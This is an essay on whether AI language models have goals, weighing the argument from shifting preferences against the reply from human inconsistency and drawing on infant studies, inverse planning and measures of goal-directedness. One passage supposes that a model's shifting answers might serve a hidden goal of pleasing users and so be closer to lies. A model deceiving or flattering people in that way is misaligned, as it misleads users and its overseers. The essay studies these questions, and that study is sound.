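# Human inconsistency as a standard for judging whether AI systems have goals

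## The argument from shifting preferences and the reply from human inconsistency

Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether AI systems have goals. Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A common argument against crediting these models with goals is that the preferences they state may change when the question is reworded. The usual reply is that people are inconsistent in the same way. Psychologists have spent half a century documenting how human choices depend on the wording of a question, the order of the options and the chooser's situation, yet hardly anyone concludes that people have no goals.

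Much hangs on a few words. A goal, here, is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about across some range of circumstances. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, which shows in choices or statements. Coherence is the degree to which a system's preferences and actions fit a single ranking or aim. None of these definitions mentions consciousness or feeling. They are close to a common philosophical usage: *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires as representations of a target state, or as rankings of such states, and on that basis defends viewing many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. (Requiring a representation asks for slightly more than organised behaviour does.)

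### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next; the program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates three things the result depends on. The first is the weights, which are the numbers inside the network. Developers set them by training, first on a very large body of text and then on example answers and human ratings, and the weights do not change while people use the model. The second is the context, which is everything the model receives on a given occasion: the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompt, the conversation so far and any documents the product has fetched. The third is the rule for picking tokens. The program may always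 pick the most probable token, or it may draw at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how often it picks less probable ones. So the same weights can produce two different answers because the context differed or because the random draw did.

A chat model only returns text to a person. An agent is the same kind of model inside a loop. Software reads some of its output as commands, such as a database search, carries them out, and feeds the results back as new context. Lin's example is GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Adding the tools did not change the predictor itself. The difference between a chat model and an agent is important for the question of goals because an observer can compare what an agent does with what it says.

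### The incoherence charge

Stephen Casper, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told TechCrunch in 2025, in remarks that MIT News reprinted, that models do not really have a "stable, coherent set of beliefs and preferences" and are "imitators deep down". His remarks drew on experiments he had co-authored. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that trivial changes to the format of survey questions moved models' answers, often by more than a standard deviation of the differences between countries. The paper is more cautious than Casper's remarks and allows that preferences may be stable in particular circumstances.

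Jared Moore, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, makes a narrower claim in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024). He explains that calling people biased means "they're going to act somewhat similarly in a variety of circumstances". The models in his study gave such varied answers on controversial subjects like euthanasia that, he says, "we shouldn't be ascribing these kinds of values to them". Their answers were more consistent on uncontroversial subjects like Thanksgiving.

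Spelled out as an argument against goals, the incoherence charge runs like this:

1. If a system has stable values, the preferences it expresses stay much the same when only the wording, the question format or the surrounding context changes.
2. The preferences that language models express do not stay the same under such changes.
3. So language models have no stable values.
4. A system without stable values has no goals.
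5. So language models have no goals.

Neither Casper nor Moore asserts step 4 in these statements. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) assume that consistency is necessary for having a value, which is roughly step 1, and explicitly set aside whether models are agents. Denying that models have stable values is a weaker claim than denying that they have goals, so the argument needs step 4 to get from the first to the second.

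The premise that a system must have stable preferences to have goals is doubtful. Someone whose opinion of euthanasia depends on how a pollster phrases the question can still be trying to catch the 8:15 train. A defender of the argument could narrow the premise to the claim that a system has a *particular* goal only if it keeps ranking that outcome above the alternatives across some range of circumstances. This is nearly true by definition, but it requires evidence about the outcome in question, and survey answers about euthanasia do not settle whether a coding agent is trying to get a program to run.

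A version of the charge from June 2026 does not depend on rewording. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model which prefers A to B should, except in unusual cases, also prefer an improved A to B. They used a language model to write seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most choiceworthy, and had models choose between each version and 30 outside statements, 20 times per pairing. A coherent model should choose the statement at least as often each time it improves. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-version series passed this test, and the best configuration reached 80.1 per cent. Yet when models compared the versions directly with one another, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. The models can evidently tell which version is better but fail to apply this in their other choices.

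The strictness of the test tempers the result. One small dip anywhere in a series fails the whole series, and the standard is an ideal valuer, who would score close to 100, rather than a person. The conclusion Ajayi and colleagues draw is also more about trust than goals. They conclude that an agent is hard to rely on if its choice in one case does not help predict its choice in the next. An agent with many goals could be unpredictable in this way.

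### Four complaints under one name

People who press the charge tend to run together several complaints, and human inconsistency answers some of them much better than others.

One kind of inconsistency is random variation. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times each at a low temperature. More than half of the questions that involved choosing an emoji to suit a tweet got inconsistent answers, while answers to mathematics questions stayed highly consistent. Zhang and colleagues argue that the answers "swing" around a stable core, which they trace to the weights, as the prompt and the model's step-by-step reasoning push the answer one way or another. They do not conclude that models lack values. In their survey data, 11 of 21 representative models had a narrower spread of answers than the population of any country.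 This comparison is too favorable to the models, because the spread within a country is between different people and gives little evidence of how consistent any one of them is. Still, random variation is the kind of inconsistency that least undermines the claim that models have goals. A model can have a stable tendency even if its individual answers vary, just as a loaded die favors one number without landing on it every time, and an operator can lower the temperature without changing the weights.

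Sensitivity to irrelevant wording is a different problem from chance variation. Khan and colleagues ran their survey tests at temperature zero, which removes nearly all of the chance, and the answers still changed when the options were reordered. The system was responding quite reliably to something that should not matter. If an agent's choices depended only on such cues, its behaviour would not be aimed at any outcome. This complaint also has the closest parallel in the psychology of human choice, so the reply from human inconsistency has the most support here.

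Preferences that shift with relevant context are hardly evidence against having goals. A driver who wants to reach the airport takes a different road when the bridge is closed, and the change of road reveals the goal. Moore accepts something similar about values: "Often, we don't want perfect consistency." It is harder to say which context is relevant. Khan and colleagues had models judge job applicants' cover letters in the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and counted shifts between the roles as instability because the roles should not change anyone's view of a letter's quality. But a career coach might have reason to judge a letter differently than a hiring manager would. Whether a given shift is a lapse or an adjustment depends on the system's goals, which are themselves in dispute.

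The last complaint is that a model has no single subject to which goals could belong. The AI company Anthropic compares a model that has completed only its initial training to an author who must model the psychology of a story's characters, which it calls personas. On such role-play accounts, asking what the model wants is like asking what the whole cast of a novel wants. Lin also denies that models have unified beliefs or intentions. Consistent answers would not be enough to meet this complaint, since an author can write a perfectly consistent villain.

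Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to crediting models with beliefs and desires, because a model with shifting preferences is hard to see as using many means to promote one unified goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that an agent playing chess has the goal of winning and no interest in the poetry written in another conversation. Or the model may have a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case its shifting answers are closer to lies than to changes of mind. The first reply accepts the instability, while the second denies it. The second also needs much more detail before anyone could test it, since almost any answer would please some user.

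### The parity reply

According to the parity reply, people are inconsistent in similar ways, so the same standard must apply to people and to models. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) works out the logic of this reply for mental capacities in general. It describes an argument it calls the robustness strategy. If a model has some capacity, it should perform well on every type of task for which that capacity suffices, so failure on one such task should lower our confidence that it has the capacity. This is sometimes good reasoning. For example, a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably not learned arithmetic.

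They argue that the inference fails when another explanation of the lapse is at least as good. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter, so the error is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Psychologists infer that people were using a shortcut, not that humans are incapable of reasoning about probability.

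Applied to goals, the reply is that people have goals even though their preferences shift with wording, question format and context, so shifts of that kind do not show that a system has no goals. Either people have stable values that their answers express badly, and step 1 of the incoherence charge is false, or they have goals without stable values, and step 4 is false.

Some of the evidence that the shifts are comparable comes from Moore and colleagues' own study, which put questions on controversial American topics to 165 people as well as to models. On its scale, 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 is the maximum inconsistency when there are two options. Across related questions on one topic, people averaged 0.29 and Meta's chat model Llama 3 averaged 0.19. Both people and chat models gave inconsistent answers about euthanasia and consistent ones about women's rights. Diyi Yang, the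 senior author, told Stanford HAI that models were sometimes more consistent than the human participants. However, the measurement probably favors the models, because it counts a person's answer as all or nothing and a model's as a spread of probabilities. When a nearly undecided person switches answers, the switch registers as a complete reversal, while a similar change in a nearly undecided model registers as a slight shift.

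Even if the parallel holds, two conclusions remain open. One is that we should relax the standard and credit models with goals. This also needs positive evidence, because the parity reply only removes an objection. Grzankowski and colleagues think the ordinary appearance of purposeful conversation provides such evidence, and that it supports crediting models with undemanding states such as beliefs and desires until something defeats it.

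The other option is to keep the standard strict and doubt that people have goals either. Few will want to accept that. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote, wrote that if his wanting something is not literally responsible for his reaching for it, then "it's the end of the world". It is easier to accept that people may have fewer and more local goals than they suppose. A woman may have no settled ranking of leisure against money and yet plainly be trying to leave the office by six. On that view, we would also judge models one goal at a time.

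### What would defeat the reply

The reply from human inconsistency fails if models differ from people, in degree or in kind, in a way that matters to having goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) proposes a difference of degree, describing model beliefs as "far more context dependent than animal or human beliefs". A few sentences in a prompt can change what a model treats as true, and models readily respond to a described situation by playing a role in it. If this is right, pointing to human framing effects is not enough to save the reply, just as pointing to ordinary forgetfulness is not enough to explain away amnesia. But the paper argues mainly from worked cases with models, and a claim about degree needs the same test on both models and people.

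They also describe a difficulty with the evidence. Observers usually infer an agent's beliefs, wants or actions from the other two. They can guess fairly safely what an animal wants (food, safety, a mate), so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a model, both the beliefs and the wants are uncertain, which makes it hard to say *which* goals it has but does not show that it has none.

A purely conversational model may differ in kind from a person because it has no conduct apart from its talk. If a person's statements conflict, others can look at what that person does, but a chat model that contradicts itself produces only more text, and Smith and colleagues see no obvious way to decide which statement to believe. The difference is smaller for agents. A coding agent may say one thing and do another, and its actions count as evidence.

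Anyone who wants to defeat the parity reply has to show that a difference between humans and AI systems bears on what it takes to have a goal, which is harder than finding a difference. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a "specificity problem", which is that features that always accompany a mental state in humans may not be part of that state. People usually feel discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but it is an open question whether something that felt no discomfort could still believe. If a goal is an outcome that behaviour is organised to bring about across some range of circumstances, the relevant differences are the ones that narrow that range. A system whose aim changed with every rephrased sentence would have no goal in this sense. A system that pursued checkmate for a whole game, whatever its opponent tried, would have a goal for the length of the game, even if it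 wrote sonnets in the next conversation.

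## The least evidence from which people attribute a goal

People attribute goals on much less evidence than a consistent set of preferences would provide. *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) reports the best-known demonstration. Heider and Simmel showed 34 undergraduate women an animated film, about two and a half minutes long and made with cardboard cut-outs, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and shuts like a door. They then asked the women to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometric terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story. In the usual version, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room and then escapes with the weaker man.

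A second group of 36 were told to treat the shapes as persons, and 35 of them called the large triangle aggressive or something close to it. This shows how far viewers agree about the triangle's character, but not whether they would see it as a person without being told to. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, although their stories varied much more (in one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill). The reversed film had the same shapes and paths, so viewers' agreement on the original story must have depended on the order and direction of the movements.

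### The teleological stance

Adults might be reading a familiar plot into the film because they have heard thousands of stories about fights and rescues, which infants have not. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used habituation, a method in which researchers repeat an event until an infant loses interest and then time how long the infant looks at altered versions. The infants watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle. The researchers then took the barrier away. In one test film the small circle made the same jump with nothing in the way, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. Infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen that movement many times and the straight path was new. A control group had first seen the same jump with the barrier out of the way, so that the jump was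 pointless from the start, and those infants showed no such difference.

The researchers propose that infants take a teleological stance, which means they interpret an action as an efficient way to reach a goal under the constraints present.

1. The observer sees an action. The small circle jumps.
2. The observer notes the end state, which is that the small circle arrives beside the large one.
3. The observer takes in the constraints. A barrier blocks the direct path.
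4. The observer applies an efficiency principle, on which an action counts as a means to an end state only if no easier action available under those constraints would have brought it about.

The jump passes this test only when the barrier is in place. Without the barrier, the straight path passes instead, which would explain why the jump held the infants' attention. Someone who sees a jump and its end state but not the ground between can also use the principle to guess that something is in the way.

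None of these steps refers to a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), a later report from the same research programme, contrasts two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." The first refers only to the road and what lies beyond it. The report argues that infants start with explanations of this kind and later build mental explanations on them. The two kinds of explanation give different results when an agent is mistaken. If a chicken detours around a fence that was removed yesterday, its route is inefficient given the actual road, but efficient given its belief that the fence is still there. An observer who could not consider beliefs would find its behaviour aimless.

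### Which object, and how much it is worth

The circle study shows that infants expect efficient movement. Amanda Woodward's 1998 reaching study tested whether they also connect an action with a particular object. Infants watched an actor reach for and grasp one of two toys. Once they had lost interest, the toys changed places, and the actor reached either along the same path to the other toy or along a new path to the same toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer at the reach for the other toy. When a rigid stick replaced the arm, infants attended more to the new path, according to the review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*.

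Infants can attribute a goal to an object without seeing a human hand. In *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* (2005), Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon showed five-month-olds a box that moved by itself and repeatedly went to one of two objects. After the objects switched places, infants looked longer when the box went to the other object, suggesting that they expected it to go to the same one as before. Infants showed no such expectation if only one object had been present at first, since the box then had no alternative.

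By ten months, infants can also rank an agent's goals by the effort it spends on them. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested 80 infants in three experiments. In the first, a cartoon agent jumped a low barrier to reach one character but refused to jump a medium one. For another character, it jumped the medium barrier and refused only a high one. The agent then stood on level ground with a character on each side. Infants looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it approached the character it had worked less hard for, and for 21.8 seconds when it approached the other. The second experiment used ramps instead of barriers, and the third used gaps in the ground, so neither the height of the obstacle nor the length of the path could explain all three results. The agent reached both characters equally often in every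 experiment, so infants could not have inferred its preference simply from how often it reached each one.

### Objections to the infant studies

Infants might be responding to something much simpler than goals, but the evidence is against self-started motion as the only cue. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of how people perceive animacy, reports that babies only a few days old already look towards shapes that start moving by themselves and change speed. Several theorists proposed that infants rely on motion cues, according to Csibra (2003) in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*. However, *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* collects findings, many from little-noticed control conditions, in which self-started motion was neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to attribute a goal. *Chimpanzees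 attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* notes that children and adults do not treat an unfamiliar object as an agent when it moves by itself but at random, though they do if it selects one of two targets or steers around an obstacle.

Another explanation, which doesn't require infants to attribute a goal, is that the hand draws attention to the toy it touches, so a different toy looks new. In a later review, Woodward replies that infants respond differently to the same contact when the action is ambiguous or the agent shows no sign of being animate. This is a good reply to the idea that contact alone explains the response, but a weaker reply to the idea that infants have learned which sorts of object tend to return to the same place, because that expectation would also vary with animacy.

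Many laboratories have replicated Woodward's finding, but three-month-olds fail the same test, looking equally long at both events. Liu (2021) suggests that infants this young, who cannot yet reach for things themselves, are unsure whether a reach is an intentional action that causes anything. Liu and colleagues' three experiments on effort each reached statistical significance narrowly (p-values of 0.019, 0.015 and 0.018, the last two one-tailed). The evidence is stronger when they pool all 80 infants, who looked for 27.0 seconds at the low-effort choice and 21.6 at the high-effort one. They also registered the third experiment's design and prediction in advance. It seems safe to conclude that infants in their first year attribute goals to simple moving things, though exactly what they compute is less certain.

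### Inverse planning

One precise proposal about that computation is inverse planning, in which an observer takes a model of how agents choose and runs it backwards. Liu and colleagues start from an agent that weighs the reward $R$ of an end state $S$ against the cost $C$ of an action $A$:

$$U(A,S) = R(S) - C(A)$$

In their illustration, approaching a triangle brings a reward of 5 at a cost of 3, and approaching a square brings a reward of 1 at a cost of 2. The utilities are 2 and −1, so a perfect agent always picks the triangle. Real agents slip. The usual way to allow for this is to make the probability of an action rise with its utility:

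$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. If it is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if it is very large, the agent almost never makes a mistake. With the same reward and cost, the agent above picks the triangle 95 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 71 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 0.3.

The observer then works back from the actions to the hidden rewards and costs with Bayes' theorem:

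$$P(R,C \mid A) \propto P(A \mid R,C)\,P(R,C)$$

The more likely a reward would have made the observed action, the more credible that reward becomes. The model gives mistakes some probability, so a choice that does not fit a goal makes the goal less credible but does not rule it out.

Even a system that often acts against a goal can give strong evidence of having it, if the record of its choices is long enough. Suppose that a system with a certain goal makes the choice that fits it 70 per cent of the time, and that a system without the goal makes that choice 50 per cent of the time. Each choice that fits the goal then multiplies the odds that the system has it by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each choice that doesn't fit multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If 14 of 20 choices fit, the combined factor is $1.4^{14} \times 0.6^{6}$, or about 5 to 1. If 70 of 100 fit, the error rate is still 30 per cent,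 but the factor is $1.4^{70} \times 0.6^{30}$, or about 3,700 to 1. An observer who initially gave the goal a 1 per cent chance would raise that to about 5 per cent after the shorter record and 97 per cent after the longer one.

### Errors that follow the context

The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether the system has the goal, an error on one choice doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. Suppose instead that the hundred choices come from 20 situations, each presented five times, and that the system always does the same thing in the same situation. If it makes the fitting choice in 14 of the 20, there are still 70 fits in 100. But the repeats add no evidence, so the odds are 5 to 1 rather than 3,700 to 1. An extreme case is asking a language model the same survey question a hundred times in the same words, with its randomness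 switched off.

Errors that follow the context can also point to a different explanation. Suppose a mouse has to turn left or right for cheese, and the cheese is on the left in 70 of 100 trials. A mouse that always turns left will get the cheese 70 times. The rule "turn left" predicts every choice, including the 30 failures, so it predicts the mouse's behavior much better than the goal of getting cheese does. The calculation didn't show this because it compared the goal only with a coin toss. Putting the cheese on the right more often would help distinguish the two explanations, but running more trials of the same sort would not.

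Sometimes the pattern of errors supports attributing a goal within narrower limits. If all thirty errors occur when a cat is in the room, the mouse pursues cheese reliably when there is no cat. A goal in the sense used here needs to organise behaviour only across some range of circumstances, and the errors show where that range ends. Counting inconsistent answers would not reveal this limit.

### Measures of goal-directedness in AI systems

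MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this kind of comparison into a score. For a candidate goal, they find the noisy chooser that best matches a system's behaviour and measure how much better it predicts that behaviour than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50 for the noisy cheese-seeker and −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. The 70 per cent chooser in the worked example would score about 0.08 per choice, or about 1.65 over twenty choices. $e^{1.65}$ is about 5, which matches the 5 to 1 in that example.

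MacDermott and colleagues point out that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because both are equally predictable from the cheese. They also note that the score depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that never varies its response gets the maximum score if the "goal" is just to perform the actions it performs. They therefore warn that scoring a language model against the text it produces would be uninformative; a goal has to concern some effect beyond the output.

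Failure can also come from a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares how well models did with how well they could have done. Models had to build towers from three to five simulated blocks, and in some tasks they first had to measure the blocks with a noisy ruler. The researchers tested each skill separately and calculated how well the model would do if it used those skills fully. A score of 0 means random performance and 1 means full use. For example, a model scores two-thirds if it builds a 17 cm tower when random stacking would give 15 cm and full use of its skills would give 18 cm. Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, often because they measured each block fewer times than they did when measuring was the whole task. The ranking of the models was roughly the same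 across four tasks, which is more stable than one might expect given how sensitive the models are to their prompts.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks at the errors themselves. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way across text mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if it was heading for the target and not following a habit such as "turn left". But when the maze contained a useless key, 75 per cent of the agent's non-optimal moves went towards the key. A noise parameter would wrongly treat these moves as random. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Even so, the agent reached the target in 98.9 per cent of these runs.

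They also checked whether the agent, like the chicken with the missing fence, made mistakes because it represented its surroundings incorrectly. They used a probe, a small program trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the maze as the model seemed to represent it. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Some of these moves must have been right by chance, because several of the four possible moves are often acceptable. The agent's moves also fit the real maze better overall than they fit the reconstruction. Still, the result gives some reason to attribute part of the error to an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than the lack of a goal.

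In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the noisy-choice rule to the same model in a maze with a locked door, and inferred from its moves the value it placed on each position. These values predicted 45.2 per cent of new moves when the model had reasoned first and 29.2 per cent when it had not. Guessing among four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. The first figure is well above chance, but the values still failed to predict more than half the moves. Either the model's aims guide its moves only loosely, or a method that looks one step ahead is too crude to capture them.

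Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse heading for cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its path may fit all three. They add that the standard calculations become intractable once two mice react to each other, and conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The ambiguity about what the mouse wants is real, but it applies to people as well. A man running for a train may want that train in particular or just to be home by seven, and nobody concludes that he has no goal. The objection undermines the hope of a single number for how goal-directed a system is, but a researcher can still compare two specific hypotheses about the mouse's goal by moving the cheese and watching where the mouse goes.

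### What triggers an attribution and what makes it true

Almost everyone who saw the film attributed a goal to the cardboard triangle, which had none, so the cues that trigger an attribution are not enough to make it true. The triangle could not respond to its surroundings. If someone had redrawn the house with its door on the other side, the triangle would have moved exactly as before. The agent in Arghal and colleagues' mazes did adjust when the layout changed, and a fixed film can never give its viewers that kind of evidence.

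Researchers disagree about whether behaviour is enough evidence that a system has goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that if it is useful to describe a system as an agent, that is good evidence that it is one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the agency people attribute to them. One of its arguments is that a model's words may refer to things in the world without the model meaning anything by them. That may well be right, but the model's behaviour could still be organised around an outcome.

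Some people think that a real goal requires an internal state that guides behaviour. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for such a state in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Each prompt listed two to four small programming jobs, such as checking a list for palindromes. The researchers identified 122 attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier text to the current token, whose combined output seemed to encode the next job. When they took this output from three tokens before the job's code began and fed it into a separate run of the model, that run described the job correctly about 90 per cent of the time. When they inserted the output into an unrelated program in another language, the model usually wrote code for the same job in that language. Another language model did the grading and gave credit for partial matches.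 Cutting these 122 heads off from the instructions did little harm, but cutting off 250 hurt performance sharply, so the job does not guide the code through the smaller set alone.

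## How much rationality theories of desire require

Whether having a goal requires an inner state or only the right pattern of behaviour depends on what it is to want something. Philosophers have several theories of wanting, mostly framed in terms of beliefs and desires, that differ widely in how much coherence they require. Two invented cases make these theories easier to compare.

Dana smokes and wants to quit. She wears nicotine patches and has twice thrown away a full packet, but on most evenings she smokes anyway. The other case is an AI assistant that ranks a malaria charity above an animal shelter when writing a news article, but reverses the ranking when writing a forum post. Within either task it works steadily for its choice, looking up figures, dropping weak arguments and revising the draft until it is persuasive.

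### One utility function

Decision theory sets the strictest standard. An ideal agent has a credence function $c$, which gives the probability of each state the world might be in, and a utility function $u$, which gives the value of each outcome. It prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher expected utility:

$$A \succ B \iff \sum_s c(s)\,u(A,s) > \sum_s c(s)\,u(B,s)$$

Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if they had a probability function and a utility function. One axiom is completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Another is transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent who preferred C to A instead would need utilities satisfying $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which is impossible.

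This condition is defensible as advice on how to choose, but as a requirement for having desires it would exclude nearly everyone, because a single violation is enough to fail it. A hundred options contain 161,700 different sets of three. A person whose preferences formed a cycle in just one set in ten thousand would still have about 16 cycles, and therefore no utility function. Even Simon Goldstein, who is sceptical that language models have desires, calls the condition "most likely too strong" in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*.

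The condition can also become far too weak if we describe the options very finely. If "smoking" is a single option, Dana reverses her preference between morning and evening. If a cigarette before breakfast and a cigarette after work are different options, she may be perfectly consistent. The same goes for the assistant if "praising the malaria charity in a news article" and "praising it in a forum post" are different options. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes the extreme case of a creature that twitches on the ground and thereby maximises the utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Ajayi and colleagues make a related complaint about language models. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of a model's choices is easy, so they tested whether those choices carried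 over to improved versions of the options.

### What a money pump shows

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent owns A, has the cyclic preferences just described, and will pay a small fee to swap what it has for anything it prefers. It pays one fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then owns A again but has lost three fees.

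Goldstein argues that language models are open to this because of how they work. In his example, a model's probabilities are spread over possible rankings of three actions. The ranking A, B, C has probability 0.4, and the rankings B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A have 0.2 each. Asked to choose between A and B, the model gives A a probability of 0.6, since A comes first in rankings that add up to 0.6. By the same sum it prefers B to C and C to A, also at 0.6. A program that always picks the most probable answer will then go round in a circle. (A committee of five with these rankings, two members holding the first, would vote in the same circle by three to two each time, although every member is consistent.)

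Goldstein thinks next-word prediction guarantees such cycles as long as the model spreads its probability over enough rankings, but that isn't always true. If one ranking has more than half the probability, its answer to every comparison is the most probable one, however the rest is spread, so a program that always picks the most probable answer never produces a cycle. A program that draws its answers at random can produce one more easily, but only some of the time. Goldstein also accepts that a model that can see its earlier answers in the same conversation can keep its later answers consistent with them. His argument therefore applies mainly to answers given in separate conversations.

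Even if an agent does fall for a money pump, that doesn't show it lacks goals. Losing money is bad only for an agent that wants to keep it, so the argument assumes that the agent has a goal and shows that it is pursuing that goal badly. Dana runs a small money pump on herself when she buys cigarettes, throws them out and buys more. She wastes money because she has two desires that conflict.

Grace treats coherence arguments as describing an incentive to become more coherent. A bot buying its owner a gym membership might agree to pay $5 a week, upgrade to $7 to add morning classes, and then accept a $1 discount for limiting the owner to evenings. It would end up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. The bot may like that exact sequence of deals. But if it wants its owner to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change.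 Its designers also have a reason to change it, and more coherent bots may outcompete it. Grace adds that this pressure can't be overwhelming, since humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

### Davidson and Dennett on interpretation

Donald Davidson required a good deal of rationality, but for a different reason. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what the speaker's sentences mean, and vice versa. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and mostly consistent. If the speaker utters a certain word whenever it rains, the word probably means "rain" rather than "drought", which would make the speaker wrong every time. In the essays collected in *Problems of Rationality*, he applies the same reasoning to desires and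 values, arguing that common ground is "not subsequent to understanding, but a condition of it".

Charity leaves room for irrationality as long as most of the surrounding beliefs and desires make sense. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, an essay from 1982, Davidson (2004) calls irrationality "a failure within the house of reason", so a stone cannot be irrational. To explain how a rational creature can be, he suggests that the mind has partly separate divisions, each fairly coherent, and that a state in one can cause a state in another without being a reason for it. We can see Dana's evening cigarette as a lapse only because she otherwise makes sense: she knows what patches do, where shops are and what cigarettes cost. The assistant is also easy to interpret within a task. (Davidson had separate doubts about how computers' words connect to the world.) But charity has no numerical threshold,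 so it does not clearly settle the case of a system that makes sense in 70 per cent of its tasks.

Daniel Dennett's test is easier to apply. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this reliably predicts much of its behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards", he writes in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). The stance also has to improve on simpler predictions. Describing a lectern as wanting to stay where it is doesn't meet this requirement, because we already expected it to stay there. By contrast, someone who overhears a husband promise on the phone to bring wine home can predict that a car will arrive and a man will get out with a bottle, without knowing the route or the traffic. Dennett writes in *The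 intentional stance* that such patterns hold despite variations that "might as well be considered random".

Dennett's test requires a system to be coherent enough for these predictions to be useful. We can predict from Dana's wish to quit that she will keep her clinic appointment, and from her craving that she will go out in the rain for cigarettes. An observer who knows the assistant's task can predict much of what it will do next. This is a fairly weak requirement, and Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that very simple creatures might meet it, since the view requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

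Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for predictive gain experimentally. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and pairs of conditions from social science experiments. The models answered 16 questions about each case, some with a probability and others with a decision, such as whether to take a bet at certain odds. Smolin and Wilder used one group of answers to infer a single number for each case, representing how strongly the model believed something about it, and then used that number to predict the other group of answers.

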